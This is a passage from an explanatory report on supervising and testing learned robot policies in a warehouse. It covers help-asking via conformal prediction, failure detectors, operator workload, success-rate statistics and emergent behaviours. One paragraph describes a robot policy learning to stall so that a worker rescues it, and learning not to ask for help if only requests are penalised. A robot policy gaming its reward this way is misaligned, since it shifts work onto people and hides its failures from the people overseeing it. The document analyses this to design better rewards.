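However, comfort is a poor guide to safety. A robot 1.18 metres tall could hit someone 0.88 metres away if it fell forwards, and Gao and colleagues say their distances should complement, not replace, physical safety limits. Their participants also expected the robot and had a button ready, so the study provides little evidence about people who meet a robot unexpectedly in an aisle.

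### How a robot decides to ask

People don't have to watch a robot all the time if it asks for help when it is unsure. But language models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. An influential early response to this problem was KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a list of plausible answers.

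KnowNo's language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each choice a confidence between 0 and 1. To find out how far to trust these numbers, the developers collect $N$ past cases in which they know the right choice. Each case gets the score

$$\kappa_i=1-\hat f(x_i)_{y_i},$$

where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's confidence in the right choice $y_i$ for case $x_i$. A high score means the model gave the right choice little confidence. If the developers allow an error rate of $\epsilon$, they sort the scores and take the one in position

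$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil.$$

With 100 cases and an allowance of 15%, the developers take the 86th smallest score as the cut-off, $\hat q$, because $101\times0.85=85.85$, rounded up. In a new case, the robot keeps every choice with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$. If exactly one remains, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks for help.

Suppose the 86th smallest score is 0.70. The robot then keeps choices with a confidence of at least 0.30. An order is for a jar of honey, and there are two sizes on the shelf. If the model gives the small jar 0.48 and the large one 0.37, the robot keeps both and asks the worker. If the model gives the small jar 0.81, the robot packs it without asking.

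The method works because the score of a new case from the same source as the old ones is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 86th smallest is at least 86 in 101, or 85.1%, in which case the right choice is on the list. If the old cases all came from shop A and the robot starts packing for shop B, the 85% guarantee no longer applies. Even for shop A it is only an average, so the list could nearly always include the right choice for T-shirts but often miss it for jars.

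The promise also depends on the person answering correctly, the model receiving an accurate description of the scene, and the arm carrying out the chosen step. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

In a test of sorting toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of tasks against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. Many of these questions were necessary because the researchers had deliberately hidden some of the user's preferences. A 15% allowance for error might be acceptable when choosing a jar size, but a decision about bleach needs a fixed rule or a person's approval.

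Newer work also considers whether a request for help is worth interrupting the operator. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) note that frequent requests add to the operator's workload, while late ones can leave a failure impossible to fix. They trained a robot on records of how useful past interventions had been and how well it had progressed alone. In tests that included a study with a physical robot, the training reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

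### Predicting that a policy will fail

KnowNo checks the choice of the next step, but a policy can still fail to carry out a well-chosen step. Several detectors now try to predict such failures while the robot is moving. *SAFE* (2025) uses a vision-language-action model's internal features, the numbers it computes between receiving an image and producing a movement, to find signs of failure shared across tasks. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the policy's output movements, which would suit a warehouse whose supplier keeps the model's internals secret.

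*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that combines two signals. The first is how unfamiliar the camera images are to the policy. The second is how scattered the robot's possible next movements are when the detector samples many of them from the policy for the same images. The detector raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over a short period. It needs 10 to 50 successful attempts and no examples of failure.

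*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) separates a policy's internal activity into features that match recognisable facts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, an alarm can report that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

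| Detector and test | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Typical time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, five tasks, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way to the time limit |
| The same, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% of the way to the time limit |
| Ahmed and colleagues, four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% | 10 steps after the failure began |
| Ahmed and colleagues, real robot putting a pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |

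The stove result is encouraging but weak. It comes from the best of several versions, though the researchers had chosen that version before fitting it. Their main versions' results on the real robot could have been due to chance. When the same robot stacked cups, the detector caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. The detector's written explanations named the right failure in only three of the eight stove failures the researchers could check.

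Unfamiliar images alone would be a poor reason for an alarm, because a robot can often succeed despite them. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) changed the lighting, camera angle, layout and other conditions in 1,400 simulated attempts, and 751 still succeeded. Their detector also considers how the robot has moved so far. After 60 movements, it rated a randomly chosen failed attempt as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one about 85% of the time.

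An alarm that comes after the gripper has dropped a jar is too late to save it. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the time the failure starts. By this standard, their detector caught 48% of failures on familiar tasks with a real robot and 26% on a task it hadn't seen, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%.

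Researchers set limits in advance on a failure detector's false alarms and missed failures. In simulation, both limits held on familiar tasks in every run for which the method could certify them. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40–86% of those runs, depending on the target. A warehouse that uses such a detector should therefore recalibrate it whenever a shop adds a new kind of product.

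### How many robots one operator can serve

A failure detector lets one operator supervise several robots. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), robots work in parallel and join a queue when the detector predicts a failure. The system then assigns an idle operator to the robot that has waited longest. The detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy across four real tasks, including folding a towel.

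Suppose each packing robot makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds in 96% of them, so it fails 2.4 times an hour. If a rescue takes two minutes, each robot needs 4.8 minutes of the operator's time per hour. The operator can spend 42 minutes an hour on rescues and needs the rest for breaks, records and busy moments. With a success rate of $s$, the number of robots the operator can serve is

$$n=\frac{42}{60\,(1-s)\times2}.$$

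This gives 8.75 robots, or eight whole ones, at 96% success and 35 at 99%. The number quadruples because the operator's work depends on the failure rate, which falls from 4% to 1%.

Failures don't arrive evenly spaced, however. While the operator rescues one of eight robots, the other seven make 14 attempts between them. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of those attempts fails is

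$$1-0.96^{14}\approx0.44.$$

For 35 robots at 99%, the chance is about 50%, so a second robot will often have to wait. Shop A may handle a few fewer parcels as a result, but the wait shouldn't put anyone in danger. Each robot must be able to stop in a safe position and stay there, since nobody can promise to reach it within seconds.

Failures with a shared cause are much worse. If a faulty software update or new slippery packaging stopped all eight robots at once, the last would wait 14 minutes before its rescue began. With 35 robots, the last would wait 68 minutes. The owner could limit these waits by updating a few robots at a time and having a second person on call.

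False alarms also take up the operator's time, and Yu and colleagues warn that frequent ones would reduce output. With the sensitive threshold in the table, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time would raise about 20 false alarms an hour. At 15 seconds each, dismissing them would take slightly more time in total than fixing the real failures. The operator could then serve only four robots.

### Supervisors who are rarely needed

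Staying alert is hard when almost nothing goes wrong. If a robot makes one attempt a minute and succeeds 99% of the time, the person supervising it would see a failure about every 100 minutes. If it makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 attempts, they would see one roughly every four working weeks. They are unlikely to be watching closely when it happens, even if the law holds them responsible.

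Giving the operator more robots keeps her busy but doesn't solve this problem. With 35 robots, she would handle about 21 failures an hour, slightly more than with eight less reliable ones. But there would be about 100 ordinary failures for every dangerous movement, and she could easily start to assume that each alarm means another crumpled shirt. She also has to work out what is happening at a bench she hasn't been watching, so the alarm should come with a short video of what led up to it.

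A warehouse can measure a robot supervisor's attention by staging harmless failures without warning and timing her responses. If she often responds late, the warehouse should make the robot safe without relying on her, because telling her to concentrate harder is unlikely to work for long.

### Turning rescues into training data

Each time a person steps in, the developers can see where the policy fails and what the person did about it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces learning from such interventions to DAgger, a method in which an expert provides the right action for situations the robot has reached by itself. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over. Both are meant to reduce the compounding errors of imitation learning.

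Corrections vary a lot in quality. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when it stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Methods such as Recap, which labels every correction as good, may therefore train the robot on actions no better than its own. *ROVE* (2026) cites evidence that a mismatch between the robot and the person's controls at takeover can make the robot jump and perform worse afterwards. The safety filter should therefore stay on while a person is steering.

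Yu and colleagues make corrections more useful by moving the robot back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. If the robot has tipped over a cup of marbles, for example, the person puts them back, and the correction starts from a situation similar to those the policy was trained on. They report that, after several rounds of work and retraining, the success rate rose more than four times as much as with earlier methods that needed constant supervision, and interventions fell by more than twice as much.

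A robot can also learn to depend on rescue. Suppose it loses one point per time step, at 50 steps a second, and the program counts a rescued attempt as a success. If the robot untwists a sleeve itself, it takes 20 seconds and loses 1,000 points. If it stalls, the worker steps in and finishes the job within 15 seconds, so the robot loses only 750. Training would favour stalling. Training a robot to copy whole attempts carries a similar risk, since it may learn the mistake along with the rescue.

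One remedy is to give the robot a negative reward when a person steps in, which *UniIntervene++* attributes to a method called RLIF. *MILE* (2025) mentions a related approach that adds a penalty to training to reduce interventions. In the sleeve example, any penalty above 250 points would make untwisting the better choice. But if the penalty applied only when the robot asked for help, the robot might learn not to ask. The developer could avoid this by applying the same penalty to every rescue, whether or not the robot asked for it.

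Developers can look for dependence by tracking the share of the robot's steps that a person controls. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) calculates it over the last five attempts:

$$\rho_k=\frac{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k}u_i}{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k}T_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the number of steps under human control in attempt $i$ and $T_i$ is the total number of steps. A falling share is a good sign, but it also falls if the supervisor stops paying attention. The developer should therefore also test the robot regularly with nobody allowed to help, unless the task could hurt someone.

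### Remote operators in the home

Some home robots go on sale before they can do all their work autonomously. A lawyer's commentary on Mondaq describes NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for $20,000 or $499 a month. According to the commentary, NEO is roughly 60–70% autonomous, and a person in California wearing a virtual-reality headset does the rest. The commentary gives no source for these percentages, so they are weak evidence of how often an operator connects.

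Help from a remote operator makes a robot useful sooner, and the company can use the operator's corrections as training data. But the operator can see into the buyer's home, and the robot may also record conversations, faces, daily routines and a map of the rooms. The buyer can agree to this, but guests haven't agreed and may not know that someone is watching. Young children can't give meaningful consent.

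A company could make remote operation less intrusive by asking the householder before each connection, showing a clear signal while an operator is connected, and letting the householder close off certain rooms. Some intrusion would remain, because an operator who has to free a robot stuck in a bathroom needs to see the bathroom. Before buying, a householder should ask which tasks the robot can do with the remote connection switched off.

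## Testing a policy and reading its success rate

Someone who asks what a robot can do with its remote connection off is asking for a test result, and shop B is too when it asks how many creased shirts to expect. Suppliers usually answer with a success rate, but the same robot can get very different rates depending on how the supplier set up the trials and who judged them.

### Setting up a fair test

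The tester should fix the specification and the number of trials before starting. Someone who decides after each parcel whether to go on will tend to stop while the results look good. The starting states should vary as much as they do in the real work. At the packing bench, for example, some shirts should arrive inside out, and some trials should take place in poor afternoon light.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compared policies first trained on many tasks with policies trained on only one, and its testing was unusually careful. The institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test conditions. For each starting scene, the evaluator ran all the policies in random order without knowing which was which. A picture of the intended scene, laid over the live camera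 view, helped the evaluator put every object back in the same place. The random order matters because the light changes during the day, so a policy that always ran last would always be at a disadvantage.

Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.31% of them. That rate is low enough for testing policies that succeed about half the time, as the institute intended. It would be too high for a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, because the evaluators' mistakes could outnumber the robot's failures.

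Reporting failures by kind can reveal a fault that the success rate doesn't show. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, a policy succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 attempts. In 89 attempts the robot never moved from its starting position, so most of the failures were not due to clumsiness with the cup.

The record should also include every intervention and near miss. Suppose shop B tests the packing robot on 200 orders and gets these results.

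| Result | Orders |
|---|---|
| Packed correctly without help | 182 |
| Packed correctly after the worker stepped in | 8 |
| Packed, but with a creased shirt | 5 |
| Not finished | 4 |
| Jar cracked | 1 |

The supplier could report a success rate of 91%, 95% by counting the rescued orders as successes, or 97.5% by also accepting the creased shirts. The safety filter had to stop the arm from swinging into the aisle during three of the 182 unaided successes, and none of these rates would reflect that.

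### How much a clean run proves

A robot that completes every trial may still fail later. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a run of that length without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

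Generalist published several long runs by GEN-1, to which the rule applies as follows.

| Task | Times in a row without intervention | Upper bound on the failure rate | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% | None |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 99% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% | 99% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | None |

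The result for blocks is impressive, but the result for shirts is much weaker evidence, since a robot that spoiled one shirt in 30 would still be within the bound. Generalist also counted runs without intervention, so the bounds apply to failures only if every shirt was also folded well.

The bounds also hold only if nobody picked the run because it was clean. If a robot fails on 3% of shirts and the tester chooses the next 86 attempts as the test, the robot has about a 7% chance of folding all 86. But if it attempts 1,000 shirts and the tester then looks for a clean run of 86 anywhere in the recording, the chance of finding one is about 93%. Generalist doesn't explain how it chose its runs. Until it does, the runs show only what GEN-1 can do at its best, and the bounds apply only if Generalist fixed the runs in advance.

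The company's main claim is an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for the earlier GEN-0 and 19% for a model without the broad training. These averages match the three tasks with published rates in the table. Generalist doesn't report how many trials it ran, and it says some tasks it attempted don't reach 99%. The improvement over GEN-0 is large enough to take seriously (from 50% to 99% on the vacuums), but a shop with a different task shouldn't expect 99%.

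To support a claim that a robot's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 60 trials an hour, that would take 500 hours, or almost three weeks of nonstop testing. If the robot fails once, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$ for $n$ trials, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

Even 30,000 trials would cover only the conditions of the test. If the robot packs the same blocks on one bench under the same lamp every time, the results give little evidence about how it would perform on another bench.

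### Reading the 96% from Mercedes-Benz

When some trials fail, the success rate needs a range around it. The table shows how that range depends on the number of trials when the success rate is 96%. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

| Successes | Trials | Range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
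| 24 | 25 | 80% to 99.9% |
| 96 | 100 | 90% to 99% |
| 960 | 1,000 | 95% to 97% |

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for humanoid robots at two Mercedes-Benz plants. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apollo 2 robots, made by Apptronik and running Gemini Robotics 2.5, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed.

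| What a reader needs | What the accounts give |
|---|---|
| Task and place | Sorting brackets on working production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany |
| Status | A pilot |
| Number of trials | Not given |
| What counted as a failure | Not given |
| Interventions | No count |
| Outside verification | Not mentioned |

Without a definition of failure, the 96% figure could refer to single movements or to whole tasks, and the difference is large. Suppose a tray holds ten brackets and errors are independent. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, only about 66% of trays will be completely right. If 96% of trays are completely right, the robot places each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time. *Mercedes-Benz Aktie*, an article for investors, assumes the figure refers to single movements and concludes that four failures in a hundred are too many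 for regular production, because a person has to redo the work or the line stalls.

It is just as unclear how often people had to intervene. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the robot could correct deviations without human help, but a robot with that ability could still need a person to step in several times a shift.

The figure also doesn't apply to other work. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results for the previous model. With five-fingered hands, that model unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. With simple grippers on another robot, it sorted tools into kits 78.9% of the time. The policy at the Mercedes plants had also had a few weeks of extra training. Apptronik says it then lost very little performance when it moved to the factory. UA.News reports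 that Parada described a choice between the highest accuracy in particular settings and the ability to do many tasks.

The trial is still useful evidence that a humanoid can do this job on a working line, but a buyer who wanted to rely on the 96% would need to ask for the trial log. Világgazdaság's *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026) describes the work as experimental for now.

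### Comparing policies in many laboratories

A test at one bench can't show which of several general-purpose policies is best overall. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing over seven universities that owned the same kind of robot arm. Each evaluator arranged a scene, chose a task and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting states, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, picked the better one and explained the choice.

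The team collected 612 of these comparisons among seven policies and ranked the policies with an extended Bradley-Terry formula that accounts for task difficulty. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 attempts in all. The ranking from paired comparisons matched these full results more closely than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

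The check somewhat favoured RoboArena, because the full results came from the same tasks as the paired comparisons, while the conventional test used different tasks. But the main conclusion is plausible, since 17 tasks are a small sample of what a general-purpose policy might have to do. Evaluators also often gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently.

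The ranking is a good way for a shop to decide which policies to try, but it doesn't provide a success rate for folding linen, and evaluators in different laboratories may value different things. Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that free choice of tasks makes it hard to test a single change, such as moving a camera. Shop B would have to test such a change at its own bench.

### Trials in simulators and predicted video

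Simulated trials are cheaper than real ones and can't hurt anyone. Toyota Research Institute usually ran 200 for each combination of task, policy and conditions, four times as many as on real robots. It expected higher success rates in simulation, but two tasks went better in reality. In one, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator cut off each attempt at a fixed time, while the person supervising the real robot could let it finish. When the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the real attempts, the success rate was similarly low. They couldn't explain the other case, placing a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table.

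Programming a simulator to reproduce crumpled linen is hard, so many researchers now use learned world models. A world model starts with a real image of the scene and predicts what the cameras would show after the policy's first movements. The policy chooses its next movements from that prediction, and the two alternate until the attempt ends. A person or a vision-language model then judges the video.

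Researchers usually measure agreement with reality by the correlation between predicted and real success rates, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, with 20 real trials for each policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies from RoboArena, each tested on the same 90 sessions. This last test was easier because the world model received each policy's whole sequence of movements, so the policy never had to respond to a predicted image.

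Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. Suppose three policies really succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a world model predicts 50%, 65% and 80%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the prediction for the worst policy is 30 percentage points too high.

World models tend to make tasks easier than they are in reality. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did so, though the researchers had only five real attempts for each task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) finds the same bias in other world models and explains that when the gripper misses an object, the model may generate a video in which the grasp succeeds. The paper's method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots.

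An error of seven points is far too large for checking whether shop B's creased shirts stay below 2 in 100, but it may not matter when a developer only wants to discard the worst of ten policies before testing the rest on a robot. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, also finds the method valuable for ranking policies even where the rates don't match. But the ranking can also be wrong for a new policy, because a model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the predictions (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026).

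The model's accuracy also depends on the task. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), additional training on state information raised the average correlation from 0.602 to 0.885, but the gains were largest for handling a test tube and blocks and minimal for a Rubik's Cube. A developer therefore needs some real trials of each new task to check the model's predictions.

The program that judges the predicted videos needs checking too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared its automatic judge with human labels on 48 real attempts. By the $3/n$ rule, even a judge that got all 48 right could be wrong about 6% of the time.

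### Why harm needs its own test

A success rate can't replace a harm rate, because the same event can count differently in the two tests. If the robot stops when somebody leans over the packing bench, it passes the safety test, even if the parcel then misses the van and the task counts as a failure. The developer therefore needs to measure both rates on the same version of the policy with the same filter settings.

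The two tests also need different scenes. A success test should resemble an ordinary day, when hardly anything dangerous happens. If somebody reaches into the arm's path once in 500 orders, a test of 200 ordinary orders probably wouldn't include that event or show whether the robot would stop.

Deliberately difficult scenes solve much of this problem. If situation $i$ arises in a share $f_i$ of orders and the robot causes harm in a share $h_i$ of those, the overall harm rate is

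$$H=\sum_i f_i h_i.$$

The warehouse can estimate $f_i$ by watching the aisle and $h_i$ by staging the situation with a padded dummy. If the robot stops in time in all 60 staged trials, the upper bound on $h_i$ is 5%. With $f_i$ at one in 500 orders, people reaching into the arm's path would be harmed in at most one in 10,000 orders. Ordinary trials would need 30,000 orders without harm to support the same bound.

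The saving depends on the dummy moving as people do, including quickly and from behind a stack of boxes, and on the estimate of one in 500 being right. If people start reaching in twice as often, the bound doubles. The calculation also leaves out any danger that nobody thought to stage. *EnvTrap* found that robots often repeat the same movement after a new layout has made it hazardous, so testers could stage familiar orders with something dangerous moved into the robot's usual path.

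Difficult scenes can also reveal differences between policies that look alike in easy ones. Toyota Research Institute used simulations of 16 tasks from the training data to compare single-task policies with policies that had broad training and extra practice on the task. The broadly trained policies were clearly better on 3 tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 when conditions differed from those in training. These tests measured success, but the same could easily be true of safety. For example, two policies might both keep clear of a dummy that stands still, while only one avoids a dummy that steps forward.

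Learned world models are a poor substitute for these staged trials at present. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists a policy's risk profile among the things a world model should reproduce, but its main measure of quality is the correlation between success rates. A world model that shows a missed grasp as successful might also show the arm stopping short of a person it would have hit. World models can still help developers look for situations worth staging.

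Staged trials can damage equipment or hurt the people running them. Before RoboArena sends a new policy to its evaluators, a specially trained person runs it on several scenes and tasks, ready to step in if it moves dangerously. The warehouse should do the same with every update to the policy, starting at low speed with nobody within the robot's reach. It should then repeat the staged trials, because the old version's 60 clean stops don't bound the new version's failure rate.

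## Deciding whether an untrained behaviour is useful or hazardous

During staged trials, a robot sometimes does something nobody taught it. Suppose a tester at the packing bench leaves a jar jammed across the mouth of a parcel, and the robot picks the parcel up and shakes it until the jar drops in. No packing demonstration included shaking, and neither shop's specification mentions it. The order succeeds, but the warehouse has to decide whether the robot should do this again.

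An emergent behaviour is something a policy does that its developers neither programmed nor demonstrated for that task. The companies that train general-purpose policies present such behaviours as a major strength, though Generalist adds that they can be "at times a liability".

### What the companies have reported

Generalist describes GEN-1 sorting car parts into kits. If a knock leaves a washer badly placed in the gripper, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, adjust its grip by pushing the washer partway into its slot, or take hold of it with the other hand. The company also mentions robots shaking a bag to seat an object and reaching for things that fall. Generalist's *physical commonsense*, an essay about the earlier GEN-0, shows similar recoveries, such as nudging a container away from the wall of a bin to make room for the fingers.

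GEN-1.5's tool use departs further from the demonstrations. Generalist trained the model on five minutes of demonstrations in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush. Given a banana instead of the brush, the robot swept with the banana. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. In another test, a sheet of paper covered the bowl, which it never did in the demonstrations. The robot moved the paper aside to put the block in, and sometimes put the paper back afterwards.

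When Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better with step-by-step coaching.

According to Physical Intelligence, the same model succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had collected no laundry data for those arms. Ten experienced remote operators who had never folded a shirt with these arms made three attempts each, without practice, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. An attempt counted as a success if it included three folds, each within 13 centimetres of the intended line, and the finished shirt received full marks.

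| Behaviour | Evidence of how often it works |
|---|---|
| GEN-1 regrasping a washer, shaking a bag, reaching for falling objects | Description and video, no counts |
| GEN-1.5 using a banana or dustpan, moving the paper | Description and video, no counts |
| π0.7 trying the air fryer alone | Video of an unfinished attempt |
| π0.7 using the air fryer with coaching | Attempts scored out of four, for opening it, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing it |
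| π0.7 folding shirts on the new arms | 80% success, 85.6% average progress |

The shirt result is the best measured of these, but the match with the human operators is less exact than it looks. Thirty yes-or-no attempts can't produce a success rate of 80.6%, and the company doesn't state how many attempts the robot made. Even if the robot and the operators had each made 30 attempts, their true success rates could easily differ by ten percentage points.

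Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 averaged a 59% success rate on simple tasks after seeing one demonstration and 83% after brief training on about 50. Neither figure measures how often its improvisations work. A video shows that a robot can sweep with a banana, but a buyer also needs to know how often the robot tried something similar and damaged the goods.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Before calling a behaviour emergent, developers should look for it in the training data. Physical Intelligence did this for π0.7's use of an air fryer. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer in a home, and some recordings of another type of arm in DROID, a public collection of robot data. These looked quite different from what π0.7 did. The company concludes that the model probably combined them with general knowledge from the web.

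Calling a behaviour "emergent" may only mean that nobody found its source, a serious concern for models trained on so much data. GEN-1 learned from recordings of people, who often shake bags to settle what is inside. Generalist searched descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes for precedents for the dustpan, but such a search would miss a movement that no description mentioned, such as a shake in a scene labelled "packing groceries". Physical Intelligence acknowledges that its data may also contain a relevant skill under another label or as an incidental part of another task.

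Searching images and recorded movements as well as labels would find more of these cases. A stronger test is to remove the suspected recordings, train the policy again and see whether the behaviour disappears. Physical Intelligence ran a broad version of this test on short, unfamiliar tasks. Removing the 20% of its robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance much more than removing a random 20%. This is good evidence that varied data helps a policy handle new tasks, but it doesn't show which recordings a particular movement came from.

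Retraining a large policy for every suspect recording would cost too much. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a cheaper estimate called an influence function. If $f$ measures what the policy does and the developers remove one example $z$ from a training set of $n$, the change in $f$ is roughly

$$\Delta f\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,\Psi(z),$$

where $\Psi(z)$ is the rate at which $f$ would rise if training gave that example slightly more weight. Suppose $f$ is the share of staged trials in which the packing robot shakes a parcel. With 10,000 examples and an influence of 200, removing the example would cut shaking by about two percentage points.

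*CUPID* (2025) applies this idea to robots by estimating how each demonstration affects the policy's performance when it runs on its own. The estimate is approximate, and the researchers expect averaging over several trained versions of the policy to improve it. The method also assesses demonstrations one at a time, so if thousands of them each contributed a little to the shaking, none might stand out.

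The sceptic is probably right that many emergent behaviours recombine things in the data. Physical Intelligence largely accepts this, but replies that generalisation means recombining known skills and that the practical consequences are similar either way. They are similar in the warehouse too, where a shake the robot copied from somebody's kitchen can crack a jar as easily as a new one. Knowing the source can still help the developers predict when the behaviour will appear and decide which recordings to relabel or remove.

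### A student team's household robot

Untrained behaviour isn't always as welcome as it is in company videos. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a master's student at the University of Toronto, describes six weeks of training a simulated humanoid for the BEHAVIOR challenge. The team's final score was 1.78%. According to BEHAVIOR, the winner of the 2025 challenge scored 26% with partial credit and fully completed 12.4% of the held-out tests.

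After training on 22 household tasks, the robot began to retry failed actions. If it failed to grasp an object, it backed up, turned and tried again. If it hit a door frame, it changed its angle of approach. The student writes that no demonstration contained these recoveries, but doesn't describe how the team checked thousands of examples.

The policy also learned a harmful shortcut. It used the robot's joint positions to continue whatever movement was already under way. This predicted the movements in held-out recordings well, so the usual measure of training progress looked excellent. But when the policy controlled the robot, the robot mostly jittered on the spot, because the policy had never learned to start a movement. The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions in many of the training examples.

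A third problem was that the robot would carry a box to the garage and leave again without putting it down. The policy was making a new plan at every step. When the team had it commit to 50 movements at a time, or about two seconds, success at navigation rose from roughly 30% to 100%. However, the robot did not use its cameras during those two seconds, which is long enough for somebody to step into the aisle at the packing bench.

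The student argues that helpful and dangerous behaviours emerge by the same mechanism, since the team predicted neither and found both by watching the robot. But failing to predict two behaviours doesn't show that they share a cause. The policy was also so weak that its faults may not be typical. Forgetting, for example, may be easier to fix than the post suggests. The 2026 runners-up (He et al.) gave their policy images from the previous two seconds and an estimate of task progress. Their system did far better, though they didn't measure how much each addition helped.

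The account is best read as a practitioner's observation. Its most useful lesson for a warehouse is that the same behaviour can be good or bad depending on what the robot encounters. A robot that hits a door frame can sensibly back off and try again, but one that hits a person should stop.

### Reproducing the behaviour and scoring it

The warehouse can't judge the shaking from one success, which may have been luck, so the tester should first try to reproduce it under controlled conditions. Each trial should repeat the same disturbance, a jar jammed across the parcel's opening, from closely matched starting positions. In a randomly chosen half of the trials, the robot should stop and call the worker instead of improvising. Without that comparison, the tester can't tell how much the shaking helps.

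The tester should then vary whatever might change the result, such as the weight of the goods, how full the parcel is and whether a padded dummy stands in the aisle. The tests should also include ordinary orders, because a robot that has started shaking every parcel, rather than only jammed ones, puts all of 1,000 orders at risk of breakage instead of about 40.

Generalist reports that improvisation becomes stronger when a model has had fewer steps of training on the task, presumably because it stays closer to its broad original training. The company gives no counts, but the report is a good reason to test the exact version of the policy that the warehouse will run.

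Next, the tester scores each attempt against both shops' specifications, including the forbidden actions.

| What the robot does | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Shakes a parcel that holds only clothes | Passes | Passes if no crease on the front exceeds 3 cm |
| Shakes a parcel that holds a jar | Passes as written, if the jar survives | The same, if the shirt also passes |
| Swings the parcel past the bench edge while someone is in the aisle | Fails | Fails |

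The second row shows a gap in both shops' rules. Both forbid pressing on a parcel with a jar in it, but neither considered shaking. Rules often miss untrained behaviours because people write prohibitions about actions they can imagine. The tester should ask the shops what they want before shaking is accepted simply because it works.

Some of the companies' examples would look different under the same check. Sweeping with a banana gets the block into the bowl, but a shopkeeper about to sell the banana would object. Moving the paper off the bowl is useful if the paper fell there by accident, but a mistake if somebody put it there to keep dust out.

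### What the rescues are worth

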